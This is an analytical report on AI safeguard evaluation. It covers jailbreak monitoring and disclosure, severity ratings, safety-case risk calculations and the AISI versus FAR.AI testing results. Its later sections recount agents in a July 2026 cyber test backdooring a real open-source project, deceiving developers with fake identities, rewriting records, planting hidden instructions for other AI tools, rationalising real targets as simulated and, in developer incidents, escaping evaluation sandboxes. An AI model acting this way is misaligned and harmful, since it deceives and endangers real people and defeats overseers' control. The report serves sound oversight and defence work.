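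AISI worked with bans switched off, so it could only count flags. Its tests don't show how quickly OpenAI closes accounts, whether OpenAI would have recognised a new account as belonging to the same attacker, or how the attacker would adapt. Someone who expects a ban might practise on a model with no monitoring and try only the most promising attacks on the real target, which could greatly reduce the number of flags. To measure these things, a developer could give a separate team ordinary accounts, leave enforcement on and count how many accounts the team loses before it succeeds.

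Flags raised while a jailbreak is being developed are also a poor guide to what happens afterwards. The finished jailbreak may set off few flags, and its inventor can give it to people who never had to risk their own accounts developing it. Monitoring may still catch these people if their project is long. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would have to return repeatedly for help with problems specific to their own work.

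### Borrowing from software security

Monitoring misses some attacks, so developers also rely on outsiders to report them. Software companies have long done the same, usually through coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the company time to fix it and then publishes the details.

On 2 September 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on adapting this arrangement to jailbreaks. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* suggests principles for programmes that accept reports and for bug bounties. According to Rowe in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, the advice drew on the NCSC's existing guidance for software and on AISI's experience of testing safeguards and judging a Gray Swan competition.

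The agencies mainly advised developers to have mature security procedures before inviting reports, because otherwise they may mishandle them. Developers should also first address known weaknesses, define what counts as a success, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each a unique identifier. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* adds that the agencies expected sorting the reports to be a lot of work, and warned that having a programme does not by itself make a model safer.

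Fixing a jailbreak differs from fixing a software bug in several ways. An engineer can usually trace a software bug to a definite cause in the code and rewrite it. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that data shapes a machine-learning model, so its weaknesses are often harder to pinpoint, though they can be easy to exploit. Engineers may be able to show that an attack now fails without knowing exactly what was wrong.

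The danger of a jailbreak also depends on where someone uses the model. The same technique might produce a rude poem from a shop's chatbot and a working attack from an agent with access to hacking tools. AISI and the NCSC left open how to rate a weakness when the tester doesn't know how companies will deploy the model, and how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models. The company that wrote faulty software normally repairs it, but when a jailbreak exploits behaviour common to many models, no single company is responsible for fixing it, and one company's repair leaves the others exposed. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, therefore treats universal jailbreaks as coordination problems instead of bugs in one company's product.

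When AI developers run a model on their own computers, a repair protects every user at once. This gives them one advantage over developers of ordinary software, whose users may leave a patch uninstalled for months.

Some existing procedures for reporting security problems, such as contact points, tracking numbers and agreed delays before publication, suit jailbreaks well enough, but rating the danger and warning other developers require new rules. *Position* (2024), a paper on reporting AI security problems, seems too pessimistic in predicting that attempts to adapt existing procedures are "doomed to fail", partly because of disputes over intellectual property and over who owns a vulnerability.

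### Receiving reports

In a full response to a jailbreak, the developer receives the report, rates the danger, reproduces the attack, blocks it temporarily, builds a lasting fix, warns other developers and publishes what it safely can. Reproduction and lasting fixes work much the same way whether the report comes from AISI or a stranger, but a stranger may have trouble getting the report to the right person.

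The NCSC's *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit v2*, which covers software, recommends a dedicated email address or web form so that reports reach someone who can fix the problem. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI companies in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% provided no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

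A reporting address only helps if someone competent reads the messages. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. His evidence included redacted screenshots of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, describe the case in a critique of the whole disclosure system (Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*). Both men find and report jailbreaks, so they have a stake in better treatment for people who report them, but they also know the problem first-hand.

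Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, as of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google, Meta and xAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for security flaws. Google said such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, and it preferred users to report bad answers inside the product. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they found a thumbs-down button, with no way to describe the method behind an answer, and received no acknowledgement. Google may be right that lasting repairs take time, but urgent reports should still be easy to send.

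OpenAI's and Anthropic's bug bounties for biological, chemical and nuclear jailbreaks have a different drawback. Researchers must apply, and those accepted sign non-disclosure agreements that cover their findings. Anthropic's terms forbid them from revealing even fixed jailbreaks without permission. Secrecy is necessary while an attack still works, because a published universal jailbreak could help someone build a weapon. Once the developer has fixed the vulnerability, a general description of the attack would usually do little harm, and a permanent ban on publication mainly protects the company's reputation.

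The agreements can also deter the people a developer most needs. When OpenAI announced a biological bounty for GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that participants would have to stay silent and could not appeal if OpenAI rejected their work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one commenter who was interested in the subject but thought the agreement was too much to ask. A few forum comments are weak evidence of how many skilled researchers the agreements deter, but nobody outside the companies has better data.

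After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a less restrictive channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay, but Anthropic has argued that finders might be tempted to sell jailbreaks on the black market if they lack well-paid channels for reporting them. AISI and the NCSC listed what the right incentives are among their open questions, and a programme that both paid finders and let them publish would be a good test.

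Developers also have to make their reporting channels compatible with monitoring. An honest researcher who looks for jailbreaks breaks the usage rules and sets off the same flags as an attacker. Unless these researchers have some protection, a developer that gets better at banning attackers will also ban more of the people who might have reported jailbreaks to it.

### Rating the danger

Without an agreed rating, a developer and a government can disagree about how serious a reported jailbreak is, as happened with Amazon's report on Fable 5. Anthropic's leaders told the administration that the technique revealed no flaw in Fable's safety systems. Officials evidently considered the report serious enough for export controls. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who had read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's reaction "seems way out of line" with its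 contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

The technique would probably have rated very low on Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, because weaker models could do the same things. But such a rating depends almost entirely on who compares the models and which targets they choose. Officials who distrusted Anthropic's tests would also have distrusted its rating. A shared scale is therefore most useful if an independent body, such as CAISI, can score the important cases.

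The common rating system that OpenAI was defining with industry partners in September 2026 is probably the Jailbreak Rating Framework, which the Frontier Model Forum released in November. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* observed that the framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft. It uses much the same four criteria, each scored from zero to three. Breadth and gain in ability measure severity, while ease of use and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The final rating runs from low to critical, and the score for gain in ability limits how far the other scores can raise or lower it. A top score for gain in ability means that the jailbroken model is about as capable as one with no safeguards.

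As with Anthropic's scale, a technique's score can fall as ordinary tools improve, so ratings from different years are hard to compare. A developer's average rating could fall because its defences improved or because attackers got better tools elsewhere.

The breadth score is also rather coarse. A jailbreak that works without redesign on two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware, gets the same maximum score as one that works on every prohibited request. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on this version of its scale. Both the forum's scale and Anthropic's cover only cyber jailbreaks, so neither would help rate the biological jailbreaks that AISI found in 2025.

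### Blocking an attack quickly

A developer that receives a serious report needs to act before it can retrain a classifier. It can block a wider range of requests, restrict suspicious accounts, send risky requests to a weaker model or withdraw the model altogether. These measures all inconvenience honest users, so they are best used temporarily, while engineers work on a more precise fix.

The most drastic response, suspending a model, can disrupt all of its users, as happened with Fable 5. The government's order of 12 June 2026 covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with stricter safeguards, although users had already found the original version too restrictive, according to The Decoder. Nearly three weeks without the model was a severe consequence for a technique that weaker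 models could match.

OpenAI has a rapid-response programme that investigates and deals with new jailbreaks around the clock. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels at all hours. It also promised to start introducing preliminary defences against the most severe class of jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. Its example was a jailbreak that someone was already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. Anthropic did not say a jailbreak had to be that harmful to qualify, but if it reserved its fastest response for such cases, the response would often come too late.

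Neither company has published how quickly its team responds. The most useful figures would be the time from a report to the first temporary block, the time to a lasting fix, and the number of harmless requests the temporary block stopped. Developers could publish all three without helping attackers.

### Warning other developers and the public

A universal jailbreak reported to one company may also work on other companies' models. A Frontier Model Forum agreement lets members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about such attacks, but how much they use it is not public. Bounty agreements can hinder sharing because it isn't clear that they allow a participant to warn a second company.

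Anthropic has promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share the new safeguards so that officials can test them. This could help CAISI see whether the same attack works elsewhere. The commitment is voluntary, though, and Anthropic decides what counts as significant.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. It would accept reports all year, rate them by a common standard and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would then have a limited time to fix the problem. Afterwards, the clearinghouse would help the person who reported the jailbreak publish their findings, pay them a bounty from a fund supported by the companies and release figures on how long each fix took.

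Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated fixes among software companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process. The tool is at an early stage, and developers can choose whether to take part.

A clearinghouse would hold working attacks on many companies' models, so a thief who broke into it could do more damage than by breaking into any one developer. It would also need staff who could judge dangerous biology as well as computer security. But people who find jailbreaks would no longer depend on a company that has reasons to call a jailbreak minor, and when one developer fixes a weakness, its competitors could learn about it too.

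Publishing a jailbreak needs more care than publishing a software flaw, because the attack may still work on models whose developers haven't fixed the weakness or whose weights are already public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest keeping the full prompts and harmful answers secret, while letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. This is a sensible compromise because customers and governments can learn that a defence failed without anyone being given the means to repeat the attack.

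## Judging whether the defences are strong enough

A developer can fix every jailbreak that testers report and still not know whether its defences are good enough for release. It has to decide how much protection the model needs, and then judge whether the evidence shows that the defences provide it. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out five steps for doing this.

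The developer starts by stating what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes. For example, a rule against users carrying out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such attacks. OpenAI does something similar in its system card for GPT-5.6. In biology, it mainly worries about the model helping novices make or obtain a known threat. In computer security, it lists three disasters: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw in widely used software that lets an attack spread by itself, and a multibillion-dollar break-in at international banks.

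Next, the developer describes its safeguards, including those that keep attackers off the system and those that keep the other defences working over time. It then gathers evidence from red-teaming, fixed sets of test prompts and automated attacks. AISI recommends that outsiders collect or check this evidence. Because new jailbreaks keep appearing, the developer also plans how it will reassess the safeguards after launch. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and ideally publishes its reasoning with the sensitive parts removed.

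These steps make the decision more orderly, but they don't set how strong the defences must be. Two developers could follow all five, and one might release a model whose defences experts had broken in an hour while the other held back a model whose defences had lasted a week. According to the security company F5, Anthropic argued in the dispute over Claude Fable 5 that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product, but Anthropic and the government had no agreed threshold to measure the jailbreak against.

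UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (May 2025) addresses what developers should measure and what result they should require for a given level of risk.

### Turning testers' hours into an estimate of risk

AISI proposed using a safety case, a form of argument that engineers already use for dangerous equipment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a British defence standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. If a model is too weak to help an attacker, the developer can argue that. Otherwise, the developer has to show that its safeguards keep the risk down.

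Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote such an argument for an imaginary developer. The main claim is that the AI assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, measured for example in deaths per year. Three claims support it:

- The assistant can add serious risk in only one way, by helping novices along a particular route to causing harm.
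- The safeguards and the developer's procedures keep the risk from that route below the limit.
- The safeguards stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

Most of the work goes into the second claim. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the route, and red-teamers try to get them answered in any order. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a helpful-only model's answer. Each red-teamer's results form a curve showing how many requests they had got answered after a given time. The red-teamers keep their accounts throughout, so the developer adds the time they would have lost to bans.

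The developer then estimates how much this extra time would reduce an attacker's chances. Experts supply *p(t)*, the chance that a novice succeeds after working for time *t*, and *f(t)*, which describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage from a success. Safeguards delay the attacker's progress. Suppose that a novice makes *Q* requests a day and that getting *r* requests past the safeguards takes *E(r)* extra days. The novice then needs *r/Q + E(r)* days to reach the chance of success that an unprotected model would have given after *r/Q* days. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

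This example uses invented numbers. Suppose that novices make 50 attempts a year, that a project takes 60 requests at two a day, and that 1% of those who finish succeed. For simplicity, suppose also that anyone who stops early fails. Without the assistant, there would be 0.02 successes a year. The developer sets a limit of 0.05 extra successes a year, or one every 20 years.

| Situation | Days needed | Novices who persist | Successes per year | Added by the assistant |
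|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 30 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Safeguards cost one day per request | 90 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| A new jailbreak halves that cost | 60 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The developer could release the assistant with the original safeguards. The new jailbreak would push the estimate over the limit, and the developer would have to respond.

The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe tests the safeguards before launch and keeps testing them afterwards. Its red-teamers also search social media and black markets for jailbreaks, as a real attacker would. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. The researchers checked this deadline with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to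 cross the limit, because novices needed time to use the jailbreak.

The argument also relies on the developer fixing jailbreaks very quickly. If a universal jailbreak keeps working, an attacker has to find it only once, and even a week's search adds little to a project that takes months. The imaginary developer therefore updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks, so the attacker has to keep finding new ones.

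### The weakest assumptions

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs. They accept that some of its assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose cautious values to compensate.

The least certain inputs are how many people will attempt attacks, how long they will persist and how much damage they will do. Few people have attempted attacks on this scale, so there is little data, and the safety case relies on expert judgement. If the experts' estimate of the number of attempts is ten times too low, the estimated risk will be too. Comparisons between defences are more reliable. In the example above, the safeguards cut successes by three quarters however many people try. The method is therefore better at showing which of two defences is stronger than at showing that either keeps the risk below a fixed limit, as a safety case must.

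The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts. A widely publicised jailbreak might well attract people who would not otherwise have tried, which would shrink the three-month margin.

A month is far too long to respond to some threats, because a criminal with a working cyberattack may need only days. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when an attacker can do great harm with a few requests, but they leave fast-moving threats to later work, which is a serious gap. The focus on novices doesn't suit computer security either, because OpenAI's list of likely cyberattackers includes criminal groups and mid-sized states, which have far more than $30,000.

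Measuring only the risk that one assistant adds also has a drawback, because a developer could meet its limit partly thanks to its competitors' bad safeguards. If attackers can already use a competitor's poorly defended model, releasing another weak model adds less risk.

### Measuring how hard a model is to break

Any such calculation needs a good measure of the attacker's effort, and evaluators don't agree on one. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research centre GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or compare them across models.

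UK AISI often measures the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both, but needed 10 minutes for the first and more than seven hours for the second. The UK government described this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

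This description overstates what two tests on unnamed systems can show. The tests measured different things, because the expert broke the first system with a publicly known technique but had to invent a new one for the second. The time taken also depends on luck. If every hour of searching has the same chance of success, a single result of seven hours is consistent with a true average of anywhere from about two hours to about 280. The second system was probably harder to break, but nobody can say with confidence how much harder.

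AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Some recent models could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. Even well-defended models were often much easier to break on subjects other than biology. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a Gray Swan competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance to attack. AISI concluded that the strength of the safeguards depended mainly on how much work the company had put into them. UK AISI's list of safeguards research, which runs to 23 November 2026, doesn't include a newer edition of the report.

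Other evaluators report the share of harmful requests that succeed. This is easy to measure on many models, but the result depends heavily on the attack. The technology company Cisco tested 15 models with single messages and with longer conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 failed against 2% of the single-message attacks and 11% of the longer ones, while GPT-5.4 failed against 3% and 25%. Amazon's Nova models did better in the longer conversations. Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate in these conversations was 45 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on, so a single setting can affect the result more than the choice of model.

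AISI also checks how much ability a jailbroken model keeps, because time and success rates don't measure this. It reports that its universal jailbreaks produce answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. A jailbreak that takes seven hours to create is much worse for the developer if the model stays capable than if it ends up confused.

### Why FAR.AI failed where AISI succeeded

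FAR.AI's leaderboard measures the effort needed to jailbreak a model in dollars. The figure is about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but more than $14,200 for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. However, AISI had repeatedly jailbroken GPT-5.6, often within hours.

The explanation lies partly in what the $14,200 means. It is a statistical estimate of what an attacker would have to spend, and not the amount that FAR.AI spent. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe the method. They assembled 67 techniques, such as fictional settings, false claims of authority and ways of disguising text, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. None was universal against GPT-5.6 Sol. If three in every 1,000 possible combinations were universal, the chance of this result would be

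0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below about three in 1,000, which means an attacker would have to try more than 300 combinations on average. FAR.AI uses the models' prices to convert this into a dollar cost. But the estimate applies only to someone who picks combinations at random from FAR.AI's collection. An expert who invents a new technique could succeed for much less, or fail after spending much more.

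The two organisations' tests also differed in several other ways:

| | AISI | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Several rounds before launch | Just after launch |
| Access | Policy wording, the monitor's reasoning and live classifier labels | The connection that any paying customer can use |
| Attackers | Specialists looking for new methods | A program that combined techniques at random, plus one experienced red-teamer |
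| Attack adapts to the model's responses | Yes | No |
| Tasks | Cyber, including long tasks with tools | Written answers on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats |
| Universal jailbreaks found | Some in every round | None in 1,500 attacks |

The most important difference is probably that FAR.AI prepared its attacks in advance and left out methods that adapt to the model's answers. These methods cost more, but Timm and colleagues say they can work especially well on the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. They give AISI's automated technique from February 2026 as an example. AISI's inside access would also have made it easier to adapt attacks.

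Skill also matters, but it didn't help FAR.AI against the strongest models. Its red-teamer chose 500 more combinations of the same techniques, and 385 of them (77%) were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random combinations. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 2% to 46%. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, it stayed at zero, so expertise was apparently not enough when limited to known techniques and fixed attacks.

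Even a large automated search can easily miss jailbreaks that a smaller search of a different kind would find. By the time OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it had used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and AISI's specialists were still finding others.

AISI's result is strong evidence that a skilled team with inside knowledge could break GPT-5.6's cyber defences. It doesn't show how long a criminal without that knowledge would need, or how well the model's defences work in biology. FAR.AI's result is reassuring about unskilled attackers who rely on known techniques, but not about experts.

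The results for Grok and Gemini are easier to interpret, because FAR.AI broke both models without inside access. The prices are less certain. They cover using the models but not building FAR.AI's tools, so a beginner couldn't expect to break Grok for $58. They also depend on how they are calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, puts the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok at $24. The technical report's more elaborate estimate is $206, or $954 for an attacker who skips the cheap preliminary tests. The models rank in the same order under each method, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the prices.

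The low prices also don't apply to biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either Grok or Gemini. The announcement gives a different impression, saying that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok "across every domain".

FAR.AI's automated graders checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were correct. They were also strict, missing about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people had checked. If that rate held for every attack, an attack that worked on 75% of requests would score only about 58%, and FAR.AI would not count it as universal. Grok and Gemini may therefore have more weaknesses than FAR.AI reported. The missed jailbreaks are unlikely to explain the zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, since attacks on the strongest models rarely got any harmful answers.

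FAR.AI based its Minimal Standard for Safeguards on the same set of attacks. A model meets the standard if none of these attacks, or similar ones that are easy to find, can reliably get dangerous help from it. FAR.AI chose attacks that other companies' released products already withstand, so a developer that fails can't say that the necessary defences don't exist. Passing proves much less. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave is open about the fact that this is not the hardest possible test, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

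FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, and use it to decide which models need closer testing. The second use would suit AISI and CAISI, because a model that fails an automated test already needs repairs, and specialists' time is better spent on models that pass. But governments can't ignore the models that fail, because an attacker whom GPT-5.6 refuses can try Grok instead.

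## When the testing itself causes an incident

AISI measures a model's hacking skills with many of its defences switched off, so a model that strays outside the test can do real harm. During a routine cyber evaluation in July 2026, AI agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI acted against real people and organisations, and AISI had to deal with a weakness in its own testing.

### What the agents did

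The agents were working on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which they had to find a protected piece of data. AISI was comparing a new range with an existing one and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. It had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents open internet access so they could download tools.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

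In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). Coincidental matches with names in the exercise had led it to two developers with no connection to AISI. The agent wrongly believed that a machine inside the simulated network would install the altered software. It used invented identities to press one of the developers to accept the code. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, rewrote the record of its changes and vouched for itself from a second account. The developer refused the code.

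Agents also sent files and messages to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI tools to read. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The iTnews article *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with several internet services and connected attack tools to the public internet.

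AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had a limited effect outside the test. The agents used an internet connection that AISI had given them and did not break out of their sandbox, the environment that separates them from AISI's other systems. AISI acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents, and that a more capable agent might have succeeded.

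The totals of 17 and two don't show how often each model misbehaved. AISI ran Mythos 5 43 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 35 times, so the share of runs with unsanctioned actions was

Mythos 5: 9 / 43 ≈ 21%

GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 / 35 ≈ 3%

Even this comparison is rough. The runs were not independent, because some agents reused what others had left behind. The Hacker News also noted that AISI had not shown it tested the two models under matching conditions.

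### How AISI noticed, and whom it told

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related tests and cut off internal access to its most capable models. It had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

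That was a fast response to the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. If a problem takes three days to detect and an hour to contain, halving the containment time saves 30 minutes, while detecting the first suspicious action saves days. AISI was also lucky that the agent used Tor, because AISI's general monitoring might have taken longer to notice an ordinary connection. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, responded to this and similar incidents by calling for real-time oversight and clear response plans, because detection after the fact would not be enough.

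Before going public, AISI told GitHub, the platform that hosts the open-source project. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. The two organisations removed what the agent had left on the platform and notified the users it had interacted with. AISI also contacted other affected parties. Anyone who might have run the code needed to know within hours, but AISI's public summary doesn't give the timing of any of these warnings.

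AISI published the summary and a technical report on 4 August, a week after the alert, and acknowledged its own mistakes. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use, because earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions. It had also not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved. In a number of runs, an error in the task prompt had made the challenge appear impossible to solve without going beyond the intended task. AISI didn't think this error fully explained the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had the instructions they needed.

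Anthropic and OpenAI both responded that the test conditions did not represent ordinary use, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı*. AISI had made the same point. But the missing classifiers explain only why nothing blocked the agent, not why it deceived people. Anthropic opened an internal investigation into the causes.

### The pause and the restart

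AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of how it designs evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) reports that AISI had made all three changes with support from the NCSC and could now resume most of its evaluation work.

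AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and had promised to add them to its cyber ranges. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in cyber tests. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reported that AISI had decided on a stricter policy of running future evaluations without internet access. This would be safer, but it could understate what a model can do, because real attackers can look up information and download tools. Access to a short list of approved sites would be a reasonable compromise for many tasks.

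The new monitoring is meant to flag or block an agent's actions during a test. AISI's designers are also supposed to assume that a capable model may go beyond its task and to limit in advance what it could do. They check that each task is correctly specified and that the agent can solve it by the intended route.

AISI called this work a first phase, and some of its evaluations had still not resumed. In August it had also promised to look for similar behaviour in past tests, and by the time it published its report it had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts. It was still settling the scope of an independent review by METR, a private research group that evaluates AI models. That review was not one of the three conditions for restarting, so AISI could resume its riskiest work before an outsider had judged what went wrong.

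The need for good containment has grown since July. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026) describes AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest cyber range, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident, never did. The NCSC cautioned that these results don't show the models could evade a capable security team. But the results suggest that an agent straying outside a test today could do much more damage than one in July.

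### Why Mythos 5 kept going

In August, AISI could not say whether the Mythos 5 agent had understood that it was attacking real people. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reported that the agent at one point concluded, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine," and continued. But the agent also seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise.

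AISI ran experiments to investigate this and published the results on 23 October. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) describes the method. Researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The edits didn't reduce the number of attacks, which suggests that confusion about the target was not the only reason for them. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out.

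AISI found evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which a model's reasoning favours conclusions that let it continue with its task. Whenever Mythos 5 misjudged whether its targets were real, it mistook real targets for simulated ones. Ordinary confusion would probably also have led it to mistake some simulated targets for real ones. Mythos 5 also reasoned this way more often than less capable Anthropic models.

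Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day, for which it replayed the incident from a particular point in the transcript. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83% of the replays. Three other models did so in 0% to 13% of replays. The attack was therefore not a fluke, and the situation alone didn't cause it. However, each replay began after the model had already made many of the choices that led to the attack, so the 83% figure doesn't give the chance that a fresh Mythos 5 run will end in one. In the original exercise, about a fifth of Mythos 5's runs included any unsanctioned action.

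The two organisations had to share evidence to do this work. Anthropic needed AISI's transcripts, and AISI studied the model's raw reasoning, probably with Anthropic's help. Some of the reasoning in the August material was a summary written by another AI. According to Obsolete, that AI appears to have refused to summarise one especially deceptive passage, so an investigator who relies on such summaries could miss the most important part of the record.

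Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. But AISI warned that biased reasoning can make models harder to monitor, because a harmful action looks harmless if the model's reasoning treats a real victim as fake.

### Testing other models for the same behaviour

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested for this behaviour in simulations, where an attack can't reach a real person. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In this way, a known failure can become a regression test for new models.

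One drawback of simulations is that a model is right to decide that its target is simulated, whereas on the real internet this would be a bad excuse. Anthropic had this problem when it recreated another incident involving Mythos 5. Anthropic (2026) reported that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of these tests, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and the 30% figure doesn't show whether they had correctly recognised the test or were using the same excuse as Mythos 5.

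Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before the model launched on 1 September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI therefore could not check before launch whether Mythos 5.1 behaved any better than its predecessor, the model behind AISI's incident.

### The developers' own incidents

On 30 July, two days after AISI's alert, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside systems in three incidents. It had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, while collecting records for METR. One outside partner had built all the evaluations involved. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

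Mythos 5 caused the worst of these incidents by uploading a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* notes that two of the affected organisations had not noticed the activity until Anthropic told them.

In OpenAI's best-known incident, its models escaped from an isolated internal evaluation through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Better isolation, by contrast, would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, while AISI's agents used the connection they had. Because the causes differed, a tester that fixes only the cause of its own incident may still be vulnerable to the others.

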